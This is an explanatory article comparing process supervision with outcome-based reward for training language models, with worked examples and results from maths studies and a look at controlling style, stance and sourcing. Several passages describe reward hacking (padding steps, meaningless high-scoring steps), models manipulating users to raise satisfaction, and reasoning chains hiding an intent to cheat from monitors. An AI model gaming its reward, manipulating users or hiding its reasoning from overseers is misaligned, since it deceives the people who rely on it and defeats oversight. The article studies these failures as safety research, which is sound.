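# Rewarding reasoning steps or final outputs to control style, stance and sourcing in language models

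## What do process supervision and outcome-based reward mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, some procedure gives each answer a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Outcome-based reward is a score for the finished answer, while process supervision is feedback on the intermediate steps that led to it.

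Most of what researchers know about choosing between process supervision and outcome-based reward comes from mathematics, where a step is a line of working and the outcome is usually a number. Developers face the same choice when they want to control a text's style, stance and sourcing, but there it is much less clear what a step is or who could grade one.

### From prompt to reward

Many current models write a reasoning chain before they answer. This text, which many papers call the chain of thought, works through the problem, and the user may never see it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a simple version in which a template tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and then its answer between another. Every token the model has written so far is part of the input for the next one, so it can use its earlier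 reasoning as it continues. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reward is assigned to individual steps, reports that R1's chains averaged about 23,000 tokens on one set of competition problems.

To train the model, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of attempts at the same question (16 in the R1 work), a scorer gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each attempt with its siblings:

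$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts and $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. If three of four attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update makes every token of an attempt a little more probable in its context if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model keep the updates modest.

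If all four attempts earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. Under this method, the model therefore learns nothing from a requirement that every attempt meets or every attempt fails.

### The two rewards and a bad step

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the finished output and $s_1,\dots,s_T$ for the steps on the way. An outcome-based reward is a single number that depends on the output alone:

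$$R(y)$$

Process supervision scores each step in the light of the prompt and the steps before it, and adds up the scores:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes outcome and process supervision in terms of the reward each token receives. Outcome supervision gives zero to every token except the last, while process supervision gives a score at the end of each step, for example at a line break.

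Scoring outcomes takes little work when an answer key exists, but scoring steps takes more because somebody has to read the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study of grade-school problems, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 positive, negative or neutral labels for steps in solutions to harder problems. Both teams then trained a process reward model, a separate model that predicts the human verdict on each step, and compared it with an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the whole solution reached the right answer. Summing the step scores, as in the formula, is one of several conventions. Lightman and colleagues instead multiply the step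 probabilities, so a single bad step can give the whole solution a low score.

An example from Uesato and colleagues shows how the two rewards differ. A man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? In the first step, the model correctly calculates that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In the second, it writes that "there are 2 days in a day", which is nonsense, but correctly multiplies 6 × 2 to get 12. In the third, it gives 12 as the final answer, which is correct.

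Suppose, as in the group of four, that three in four pass at whatever level the scoring happens, so that a pass is worth +0.58 and a fail −1.73. The training signal for each step then looks like this:

| Step | Verdict on the step | Outcome-based reward | Outcome-based reward if the answer had come out wrong | Process supervision, own score only | Process supervision, own and later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
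| 1. Six masks a day | good | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2. "2 days in a day" | bad | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.15 |
| 3. Answer: 12 | good | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

Outcome-based reward pushes all three steps up, nonsense included. If a slip had led to a wrong answer, it would have pushed all three down, including the sound first one. Process supervision does find the bad step, but what happens to the neighbours depends on the bookkeeping. The last column follows DeepSeekMath, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and every later step. The good first step then takes some of the blame for the blunder that came after it. (The labelling rule matters as well. Uesato and colleagues count everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, and under that rule step 3 would fail too.)

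Outcome-based reward can still discourage bad steps that hurt the outcome. A step that often leads to wrong answers appears mostly in low-scoring attempts, so its probability falls over many samples. This is slow when attempts are long. Zhang gives the example of an agent, a model that works through many rounds of tool use, where one wrong call at the third turn draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Outcome-based reward gives no reason to drop a step like "2 days in a day", which leaves the outcome intact, and it strengthens any step that raises the score, even one the developer would dislike. Uesato and colleagues expect these problems to be unusually small in mathematics, because wrong working usually spoils the answer. Manipulating a user, by contrast, may well raise the satisfaction that the user reports.

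### What a "process" reward can score

In the mask problem, the steps are lines of a reasoning chain, which is what most people picture. But Uesato and colleagues note in passing that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions, and papers now also use "process" for searches and paragraphs.

A search agent queries a document collection, reads the results, and queries again before it answers. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built training questions that break into subquestions with known supporting passages, such as a question about the dynasty of the father of the man who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. A query gets credit when it retrieves the passages for a subquestion that earlier queries had missed. The team tried two ways of applying this credit. Adding it to the reward for the whole attempt raised average F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference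 answer, from 51.25 under outcome-only training to 52.64. Assigning it to the words of the query that found the evidence raised F1 to 54.34. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that which part of the attempt gets the credit matters about as much as whether credit is given at all.

Thinking and acting are harder to separate than that experiment suggests. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) defines a search agent's step as a thought plus a query, so a score for the step covers both. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) finds that existing methods do not separate reasoning tokens from action tokens within a step, and according to *SmartSearch* (2026), most process rewards for search agents measure the quality of the reasoning, not the queries. When a paper reports a gain from "process reward" on searches, the reward may therefore have graded the reasoning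 instead.

A step can also be part of the finished text. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, treat each paragraph of a long report as a step. They object that a single document score rewards paragraph $t$ for its own quality, $r_t$, plus the sum of the qualities of all the other paragraphs, so a weak paragraph in a strong report is rewarded for the rest of the report. They have the model write several candidates for one paragraph from the same preceding text, score each for fit with its heading, coherence and relevance, and compare those candidates only with each other. The overall benchmark score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 35.85 to 38.84, higher than that of a version the team trained on document scores. The same judge model (a language model prompted to score another model's text) supplied both the training reward and the evaluation, which inflates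 the scores of every model trained on it, though a second judge ranked the methods in the same order. *RELATE* (2026), on advertising copy, instead scores relevance and predicted sales for the complete response, because nobody can reliably split these qualities among its parts.

The choice of what to score is decisive for transparency, because an overseer would read the reasoning chain to find out why a model did something. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from most of the large AI laboratories, point out that pure outcome-based reward shapes the chain only to help the model reach a well-rewarded answer. The chain may therefore contain things that the reward discourages in the output, such as an intention to cheat. If the reward also scores the chain, training favors reasoning that looks good. Scoring queries or paragraphs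 doesn't have this direct effect on the chain. In this respect, Xu and colleagues' paragraph scores are closer to outcome-based reward than to Lightman and colleagues' step labels, though both methods are called process supervision. Korbak and colleagues allow that process supervision might make a model reason in safer ways, and that rewarding only the output might still affect the chain, because the same weights produce both.

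Actual training runs mix process and outcome rewards. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and for properly using the markers around its reasoning. For R1, the best-known example of outcome-based training, the company added a helpfulness score based only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, and a safety score that covered the reasoning too. It also added a style reward for the share of words in the reasoning chain that were in the target language, because the chains had been mixing English and Chinese. This made the chains more readable but slightly reduced performance.

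Step scores are also ambiguous in a way that matters for the safety argument, because they can measure an outcome rather than anyone's approval of the step. *OASES* (2026) describes a system that has the model attempt the question after each search and rewards the search according to how much the attempted answer improved.

### One request, three kinds of control

Style is how a text reads: its tone, length, register and format. Stance is the position that it takes or favours on a disputed matter, openly or through framing. Sourcing is whether its factual claims carry citations that support them. A single request can ask for all of them:

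*Explain rent control in 300 words for a general reader, take no side, and cite a source for each factual claim.*

Rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge, is a good example because people disagree sharply about its effects and many facts about it can be checked. A scorer needs to see more text to judge some parts of the request than others.

| Requirement | In a single step | In the whole text | Only by comparing several texts |
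|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | No | Yes, by counting | |
| For a general reader | Partly: a technical term without an explanation | Whether a newcomer could follow the order of the explanation | |
| Take no side | Partly: a loaded word, an openly partisan sentence | Whether both cases get a fair hearing, and what is missing | A lean that recurs from text to text |
| A source for each factual claim | Whether this claim has a citation and the source supports it | Whether any claim lacks a citation | |

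Length is the clearest example of a property of the whole text. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a length penalty that a few lines of code can compute. The penalty is zero up to a threshold, then falls linearly to −1 at the limit. With a limit of 300 words and a margin of 50, a draft of 250 words loses nothing, one of 275 loses half a point, and anything over 300 loses a full point. It makes little sense to assign the penalty to a particular paragraph, since cutting any of them would fix the length.

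Neutrality is harder to score. One draft that ends with the critics of rent control can't fairly be called biased for that, because something has to come last. If 40 drafts out of 50 end with the critics, the model leans toward one side, but a scorer that reads one draft at a time can't detect it. Group-relative training usually doesn't solve this. It produces several drafts for each prompt, but the scorer marks each draft separately and the algorithm compares only the marks.

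Sourcing is the requirement with the clearest steps. The model searches, opens a page, takes a fact from it and attaches a citation, and each step can go wrong separately. Uesato and colleagues name question-answering as a task that needs a good process even when the answer is right, because a user can hardly rely on an answer without seeing its sources. An invented citation may look just like a real one in the finished text, so the scorer has to open the source to check it.

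### The original safety case

The research organisation Ought (2022) argued for supervising process before most of the experiments were done. Its post says we can trust a system because it has done well so far or because its structure is right for the task. Engineers had the second kind of reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, since they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Ought's own example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer defines the question precisely, searches for papers, keeps only randomised trials on similar people with little risk of bias, and summarises them. The question has no answer key, so a reader who trusts the summary does so because the steps were sound.

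Ought sees two benefits in process supervision. It can be used for tasks where nobody can collect outcomes, such as forecasts over decades or questions of policy, and it gives the system no outcome measure to game. Any measurable outcome is a proxy that does not fully separate what is good from what seems good, and a capable enough system will exploit the difference, if necessary by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought hopes to avoid this failure through what it calls "safety by construction", in which people understand the role of each component and have good reasons to think it fills that role.

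Uesato and colleagues explain the mechanism most concisely. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction is rewarded for nudging the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action on its merits, an action gets no extra reward when the user's preferences later change. The assistant may still influence people, but training no longer rewards it for doing so. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano and notes a newer name for it, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (MONA).

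Ought had doubts about its own proposal because engineers can almost always improve a well-structured system on a given metric by tuning all its parts against that metric, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end outperformed ones that engineers had carefully structured. Ought also expected most real systems to fall between process supervision and outcome-based reward, like WebGPT, a question-answering model that learned its search strategy from ratings of its final answers.

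OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of Lightman and colleagues' paper, says process supervision has "an important alignment benefit" because it trains the model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". OpenAI adds that the reasoning is more likely to be interpretable, and that the safer method also performed better in mathematics. If OpenAI is right, a model trained on step scores should make fewer reasoning errors of the kind that don't change the final answer, readers should be able to learn more from its reasoning about what it is doing, and its answers should not get worse.

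Lightman and colleagues tested only part of this. They trained graders and used them to pick the best of many solutions, but deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their results are evidence about whether step labels make a better grader. The study left out the further stage of training a model to produce endorsed reasoning. OpenAI also states that nobody knows how far the findings extend beyond mathematics.

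The argument also changed between Ought and OpenAI. Ought wanted separate modules with distinct jobs and little hidden state, whereas a reasoning chain comes from one large network, and Ought conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. Uesato and colleagues had warned that written steps do not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. Grading the steps can produce text that people approve of, but that text may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and Korbak and colleagues think that grading might make it reflect that computation less accurately.

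*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and dropped them. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also concluded that using a model to grade steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning high scores that defeat the purpose of the task. DeepSeek avoided learned outcome graders on reasoning tasks for the same reason, so its experience doesn't favour outcome-based reward in general. But it does mean that a step score is also a proxy, open to the kind of gaming that Ought hoped to escape. Steps are even harder to grade when the goal is a neutral paragraph about rent control, because a passing thought isn't right or wrong in the way a line of algebra is.

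## Does rewarding steps work better when answers can be checked?

When a program can check the final answer, rewarding steps reduces errors in the working and produces better graders, but rewarding outcomes gets almost as many answers right with far less labelling. The first comparison of the two methods suggested this in 2022, and by 2025 developers of reasoning models mostly rewarded outcomes.

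### The first two comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In their most process-based method, they trained the model only to reproduce worked solutions that people had written. In their most outcome-based method, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on those that ended in the right number, over several rounds.

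The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. Each model answered every test problem 96 times, and the team chose one solution by majority vote or with the help of an outcome reward model.

| Training method | Final-answer error, majority vote | Reasoning error, majority vote | Final-answer error, with reward model | Reasoning error, with reward model |
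|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The final answers were about equally good, although people had to supply only one to four tokens per question for the outcome method and hundreds for imitation. The rates of reasoning errors differ much more, but they are noisy because annotators checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% rate falls to 7.9% if both raters must see the error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. By the same criteria, the 11.4% rate ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

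Imitation also differs from rewarding steps. When the team ran reinforcement learning from the imitation model with both kinds of reward model, the difference nearly disappeared. Training with the process reward model gave 3.8% reasoning error and 12.9% final-answer error, compared with 3.4% and 12.7% for the outcome reward model.

A likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human verdicts on the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer, but they warn that this may be true only in mathematics. Their process reward model was also trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions, so the tie is weak evidence of how well step labels would work with more data.

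Lightman and colleagues collected many step labels and used harder problems, from mathematics competitions. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly gave annotators solutions that the current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the grader must have missed an error in each one.

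The team tested each grader with best-of-N selection. A fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the grader scores them all, and a program checks the final answer of the top-scoring one. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the process reward model picked a correct one on 78.2% of the 500 test problems, and the outcome reward model did so on 72.4%. The gap widened as N grew. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

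These numbers measure only how well a grader chooses among solutions. A grader that chooses well may still be a poor target for training, because the solver learns to produce whatever the grader overrates. The numbers also don't show whether the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound, since the program checked only the last line.

The two graders had also been trained on different data, so the team ran a smaller experiment using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. The model labelled the same solutions in two ways, by judging each step and by judging each solution as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking the final answers. Training on step labels produced the best grader at every data size, and training on whole-solution labels produced a better grader than training on final-answer checks.

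That last difference comes from false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. A final-answer check marks them correct, which teaches the grader to approve bad working. Lightman and colleagues think their dataset exaggerates this problem, so they treat the whole-solution verdict as the fairer version of outcome supervision. Step labels beat that version too. They argue that most solutions to a hard problem fail somewhere, so another "failed" label adds little information, while a step label shows where the failure happened. They attribute the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues to scale, because a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and more of it performs better.

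### Step labels without annotators

Hardly anyone can afford 800,000 human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a second model, the "completer". They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The completer continues the solution from step $t$ several times (eight in their experiments), and a program checks where each continuation ends up:

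$$y_t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

The soft label for a step is the fraction of completions from that step that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 if none does. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of completions needed by using a binary search to find the first error. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any completion succeeds, the first error must come later, and if none does, it must come earlier. A solution of 16 steps then needs about four rounds of completions instead of 16.

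Unlike Lightman and colleagues, the *Math-Shepherd* team trained solvers with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B started at 77.9% on GSM8K and reached 81.8% with an outcome reward model and 84.1% with step rewards. On the competition problems, the corresponding scores were 28.6%, 31.3% and 33.0%. Step rewards beat outcome rewards by about two points on both sets. But both rewards came from learned graders, and the study did not include reinforcement learning with rewards based simply on checking the answer, which later became the dominant method.

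These labels measure how often a completer reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a process reward model, which should judge the step itself, from a value model, which predicts success from that point on. Training on completion counts produces a value model. In the face-mask problem, a completer that continues from "there are 2 days in a day" and 6 × 2 = 12 will nearly always give the correct answer, 12, so the nonsensical step gets a top label. A sound step in a hard problem gets a zero if the completer is too weak to finish.

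Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained graders on labels from three sources and tested them in two ways. In the first test, the grader has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is F1, which here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. In the second test, best-of-8 selection, the grader chooses one of eight solutions to the same problem.

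| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The graders rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Solvers often reach right answers through flawed working, and a grader that tolerates the flaws isn't penalized when only the answer is scored. Best-of-N is therefore a poor test of whether a grader can judge steps, but it was the main test in the earlier papers. A simple majority vote over the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all three graders. The team got better labels by keeping only the solutions where the completions and the judge model agreed on the location of the first error. This kept about 40% of the data, and a grader trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the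 judge's labels.

Completion labels are less reliable for reasoning models, because these models correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that a model can continue from a wrong step, correct the mistake and still reach the right answer. The same paper estimates that labelling about a million steps with eight completions each takes roughly 23,040 GPU hours.

### Why reasoning models went back to final answers

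DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using a program that compared each mathematical answer with the reference or ran each piece of code against tests. Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain the model's reasoning, hypothesizing that human-defined patterns would keep it from finding better ones. The method needed a capable model to start with. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters gave no meaningful improvement on the same competition.

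*DeepSeek-R1* gives practical reasons for dropping process reward models, besides the difficulty of defining a step, judging it and preventing reward hacking. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and human ones would not scale. Retraining the grader once the solver learns to exploit it takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still rates process reward models as good at reranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which is where Lightman and colleagues had tested theirs. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, it found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation. The company adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

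*Stop Summation* (2025) describes several forms of this hacking. When the training algorithm added up the step scores, the solver wrote more and more thinking steps and made fewer attempts at a solution, a pattern the paper calls an "armchair general". With a badly chosen baseline, the solver put everything into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of grading step by step. In another case, it produced meaningless steps that scored highly because the grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score could not reflect that nothing followed. The paper proposes basing credit on the worst step instead of the sum, and adding a check of the final answer. Even with that check, one run with doubled step rewards collapsed at training step 365.

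Strong solvers also benefit less from an outside grader. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that process reward models gave little or no benefit when choosing among solutions from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, both reasoning models, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. The two reasoning models were also unreliable at grading their own solutions. On one olympiad problem, R1 approved 39 of its 64 solutions, but only 10 of those 39 were correct.

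None of this shows that outcome-based reward produces sound reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, credits rewards from checkable answers with much of the progress in reasoning models, but lists the handling of intermediate steps among the models' weaknesses. Developers turned to answer checks in 2025 mostly because the checks were easy to run and hard to fool, and because they raised the scores developers were competing on.

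### Are outcomes harder to learn from in principle?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from past attempts that record a reward for every step with learning from attempts that record only the total. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner with only totals needs more data by at most a factor that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of steps. This contradicts the usual argument for step rewards, that one number at the end of a long attempt contains too little information.

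The method is simple to state. The learner looks for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums fit the recorded totals as closely as possible, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. For every policy $\pi$ (a way of choosing steps), the estimated value $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is then close to the true expected total $J(\pi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

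$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. The coverage assumption enters through $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$, which compares how often $\pi$ reaches each situation and takes each possible step there with how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that collected the data, did so, and takes the largest ratio. If $\pi$ relies on a step that the data never contain, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

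Suppose, for example, that an attempt has 20 steps with two options each, that earlier choices never affect which options are available, and that coin flips determine the choices in the data. A good policy always takes the first option. Each of its choices appears in half the data, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2. But its complete sequence appears on average only once in $2^{20}$ (about a million) attempts, and a naive analysis of totals would need the data to cover that sequence well. Under the theorem, the ratio of 2 is enough, though the amount of data required can grow by a factor of up to $H^3$, which is 8,000 here.

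The proof has to rule out errors that cancel, because a fitted reward could be too high on one step and too low on another and still match the total. When many different beginnings lead to the same situation and continue in the same way, the shared continuation cannot cancel errors that differ between the beginnings, so some of the fitted totals would not match the data.

In a language model, the situation at each step is the entire text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues make this point about direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. When each token counts as a step, covering the steps essentially means covering whole attempts. The comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds, since both depend on the same coverage. But the large saving in the coin-flip example no longer applies,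 and the coverage requirement may be very demanding for both methods.

The theorem also concerns the information in the data, so it is of little use for predicting whether a practical training run will extract that information. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. They may well be right, but a developer who has to use today's algorithms still has to deal with the gap. The theorem defines success by the total reward. If that total depends only on whether the answer was 12, writing "2 days in a day" doesn't lower it, and no amount of outcome data will show that the phrase is an error. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the reasoning errors that Uesato and colleagues counted.

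A second result in the paper bears directly on completion labels. One can score a step by the chance of success after it, as in *Math-Shepherd*, or by how much the step changed that chance, which is its advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the advantage leaves the best policy the same, while rewarding the chance itself can favour a worse one. Take two invented solutions to a problem that the completer solves half the time:

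| | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| Ends wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |

Adding up the chances of success at each step ranks the failed solution first, because it counts that solution's high chance twice before the solution fails. Adding up the changes in that chance gives the final result minus the starting chance, so a success always ranks above a failure. Step rewards of this kind divide the outcome among the steps and add no other judgment of them.

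### Newer ways to combine the two

Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome reward model can become a step checker by accident. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) try to produce this effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called TIPS that trains a model to grade solutions rather than write them. The grader reads a problem and a candidate solution, writes a reasoning chain about it, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward directly, but graders that check the steps carefully tend to predict correctly, so training reinforces careful checking.

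Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter grader's F1 from 60.3 to 85.2 on the error-finding test that Zhang and colleagues used. The best earlier process reward model in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 with prompting alone. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher than all of them, at 87.9. The written reasoning was essential to the gain, since training a sister model raised F1 by 13.9 points with the reasoning chain and by 0.7 without it. As in Zhang and colleagues' results, a large improvement in finding errors barely changed the choice among solutions, with best-of-8 accuracy moving from 72.8% to 73.3%.

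Fan and colleagues also give a condition for when this should work. Let $Z$ be the grader's reasoning, $\mathbf{Y}$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ what the network has already computed before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ the rate of wrong verdicts. Then

$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the steps. It must be large if the outcome is hard to guess at a glance (first term), the verdicts are accurate (second term), and the step labels nearly determine the outcome (third term). In mathematics, the step labels usually do nearly determine the outcome, since a solution with no invalid step ends in the right answer.

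The third condition is weaker for agents that use tools. An agent can fail because it never ran a search it needed, even if every step it took was valid. On agent tasks, the average gain in locating the first error was 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and one model got 3.2 points worse on questions that require combining several documents. Training can also go wrong in mathematics. A weaker model's verdicts kept improving while its step labels improved and then deteriorated, presumably because it had found a shortcut to the verdict.

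Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) call outcome-based reward the dominant paradigm. In *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, they score the whole reasoning chain, rather than individual steps, on three dimensions. They compute confidence (weighted 0.1) from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. Relevance (0.2) measures whether the reasoning follows from the question, stays close to any documents supplied, and supports the answer. Coherence (0.7) is a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model's score for the logic and quality of the text.

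For each training question, the team sampled 20 responses and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring to the lowest-scoring, without using the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.8 points on a mathematics test, 8.7 on questions that combine several retrieved documents, and 7.1 on predicting what a program does. It also did better than a version trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

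I doubt the three dimensions explain much of this. When the team used the scores to pick among Llama's responses, picking by coherence alone gave a correct answer 78.55% of the time, and picking by the weighted combination did so 78.57% of the time. Picking by confidence alone did worse than picking at random. Most of the signal seems to come from a large reward model's score for the text. The comparison with answer-based training was also uneven, because the answer-based pairs were drawn at random from the correct and incorrect responses, while the other pairs were the highest- and lowest-scoring of 20 responses. Still, this design would transfer to writing more easily than the others in this group, since it needs neither an answer key nor a division into steps. It also rewards the reasoning chain for reading well, which may be bad for transparency.

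### What carries over to writing

Many drafting decisions, unlike a line of algebra, are neither right nor wrong in themselves. For example, a model planning a 300-word text on rent control might decide to open with tenants who already hold a lease. Whether that is a good decision depends on how much of the remaining text covers landlords and people still looking for a flat.

One could still score that decision with a method like *Math-Shepherd*'s, by completing the draft eight times and averaging a judge model's scores for the results. The average would measure how highly the judge tends to rate texts that begin that way. In mathematics, a program can check the completions' final answers, and annotators can separately find steps that were wrong even though the answers were correct. There is no separate fact about an essay's opening for annotators to find, so nobody could tell a false positive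 from a success. The method of Fan and colleagues would not meet its own third condition, because a text can be one-sided without containing any objectionable sentence.

Sourcing is closer to mathematics because a grader's judgment of whether a cited page supports a sentence is usually either right or wrong.

Outcome-based reward loses its main advantage in writing too, because no check is both easy to run and hard to fool. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that dependable rewards are difficult to construct for writing. DeepSeek relied on example texts for writing, and used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and supervising the process otherwise. That rule favors process supervision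 for style and stance. But the same researchers add that process supervision needs people who understand what a good step is, and two competent editors may well disagree about an outline until they have read the finished piece.

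## Does rewarding the drafting process improve control of style?

In the most direct test so far, a process reward raised a model's overall writing score by about 1.6 points but did not raise the two scores closest to style. The evidence is indirect because no published study has compared process supervision with outcome-based reward and measured style control separately. Most training for style rewards only the finished text.

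### What a program can check and what needs a judge

Style is mostly a property of the finished text because it consists of recurring habits. One technical term doesn't make an explanation of rent control unreadable, and one "moreover" doesn't make it stiff. A program can count the words or check that the text has the right headings, but scoring tone and register takes a judge model or a scorer trained for the purpose.

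Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, used both kinds of check. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the style of Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Thomas Hardy or Charles Dickens. The reward is a weighted sum of likeness to the author's style (60%), content quality (30%) and completeness (10%).

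A few lines of code compute the last term. A story scores zero if it has fewer than 500 words or does not end with the line "THE END". Otherwise its score depends on length, with 0.75 for 900 words, 1 for 1,200 to 1,600 words, and 0.48 for 2,000 words. For the content term, a judge model grades coherence, characterisation and readability.

The style term comes from a network the team trained to estimate how similar two passages are in authorship. Its training pairs came from books on the same subject, so that topic alone would not reveal the author. To create intermediate degrees of similarity, the team removed some sentences from real passages and had another model fill the gaps. In training, the network compares each whole story with a passage by the target author.

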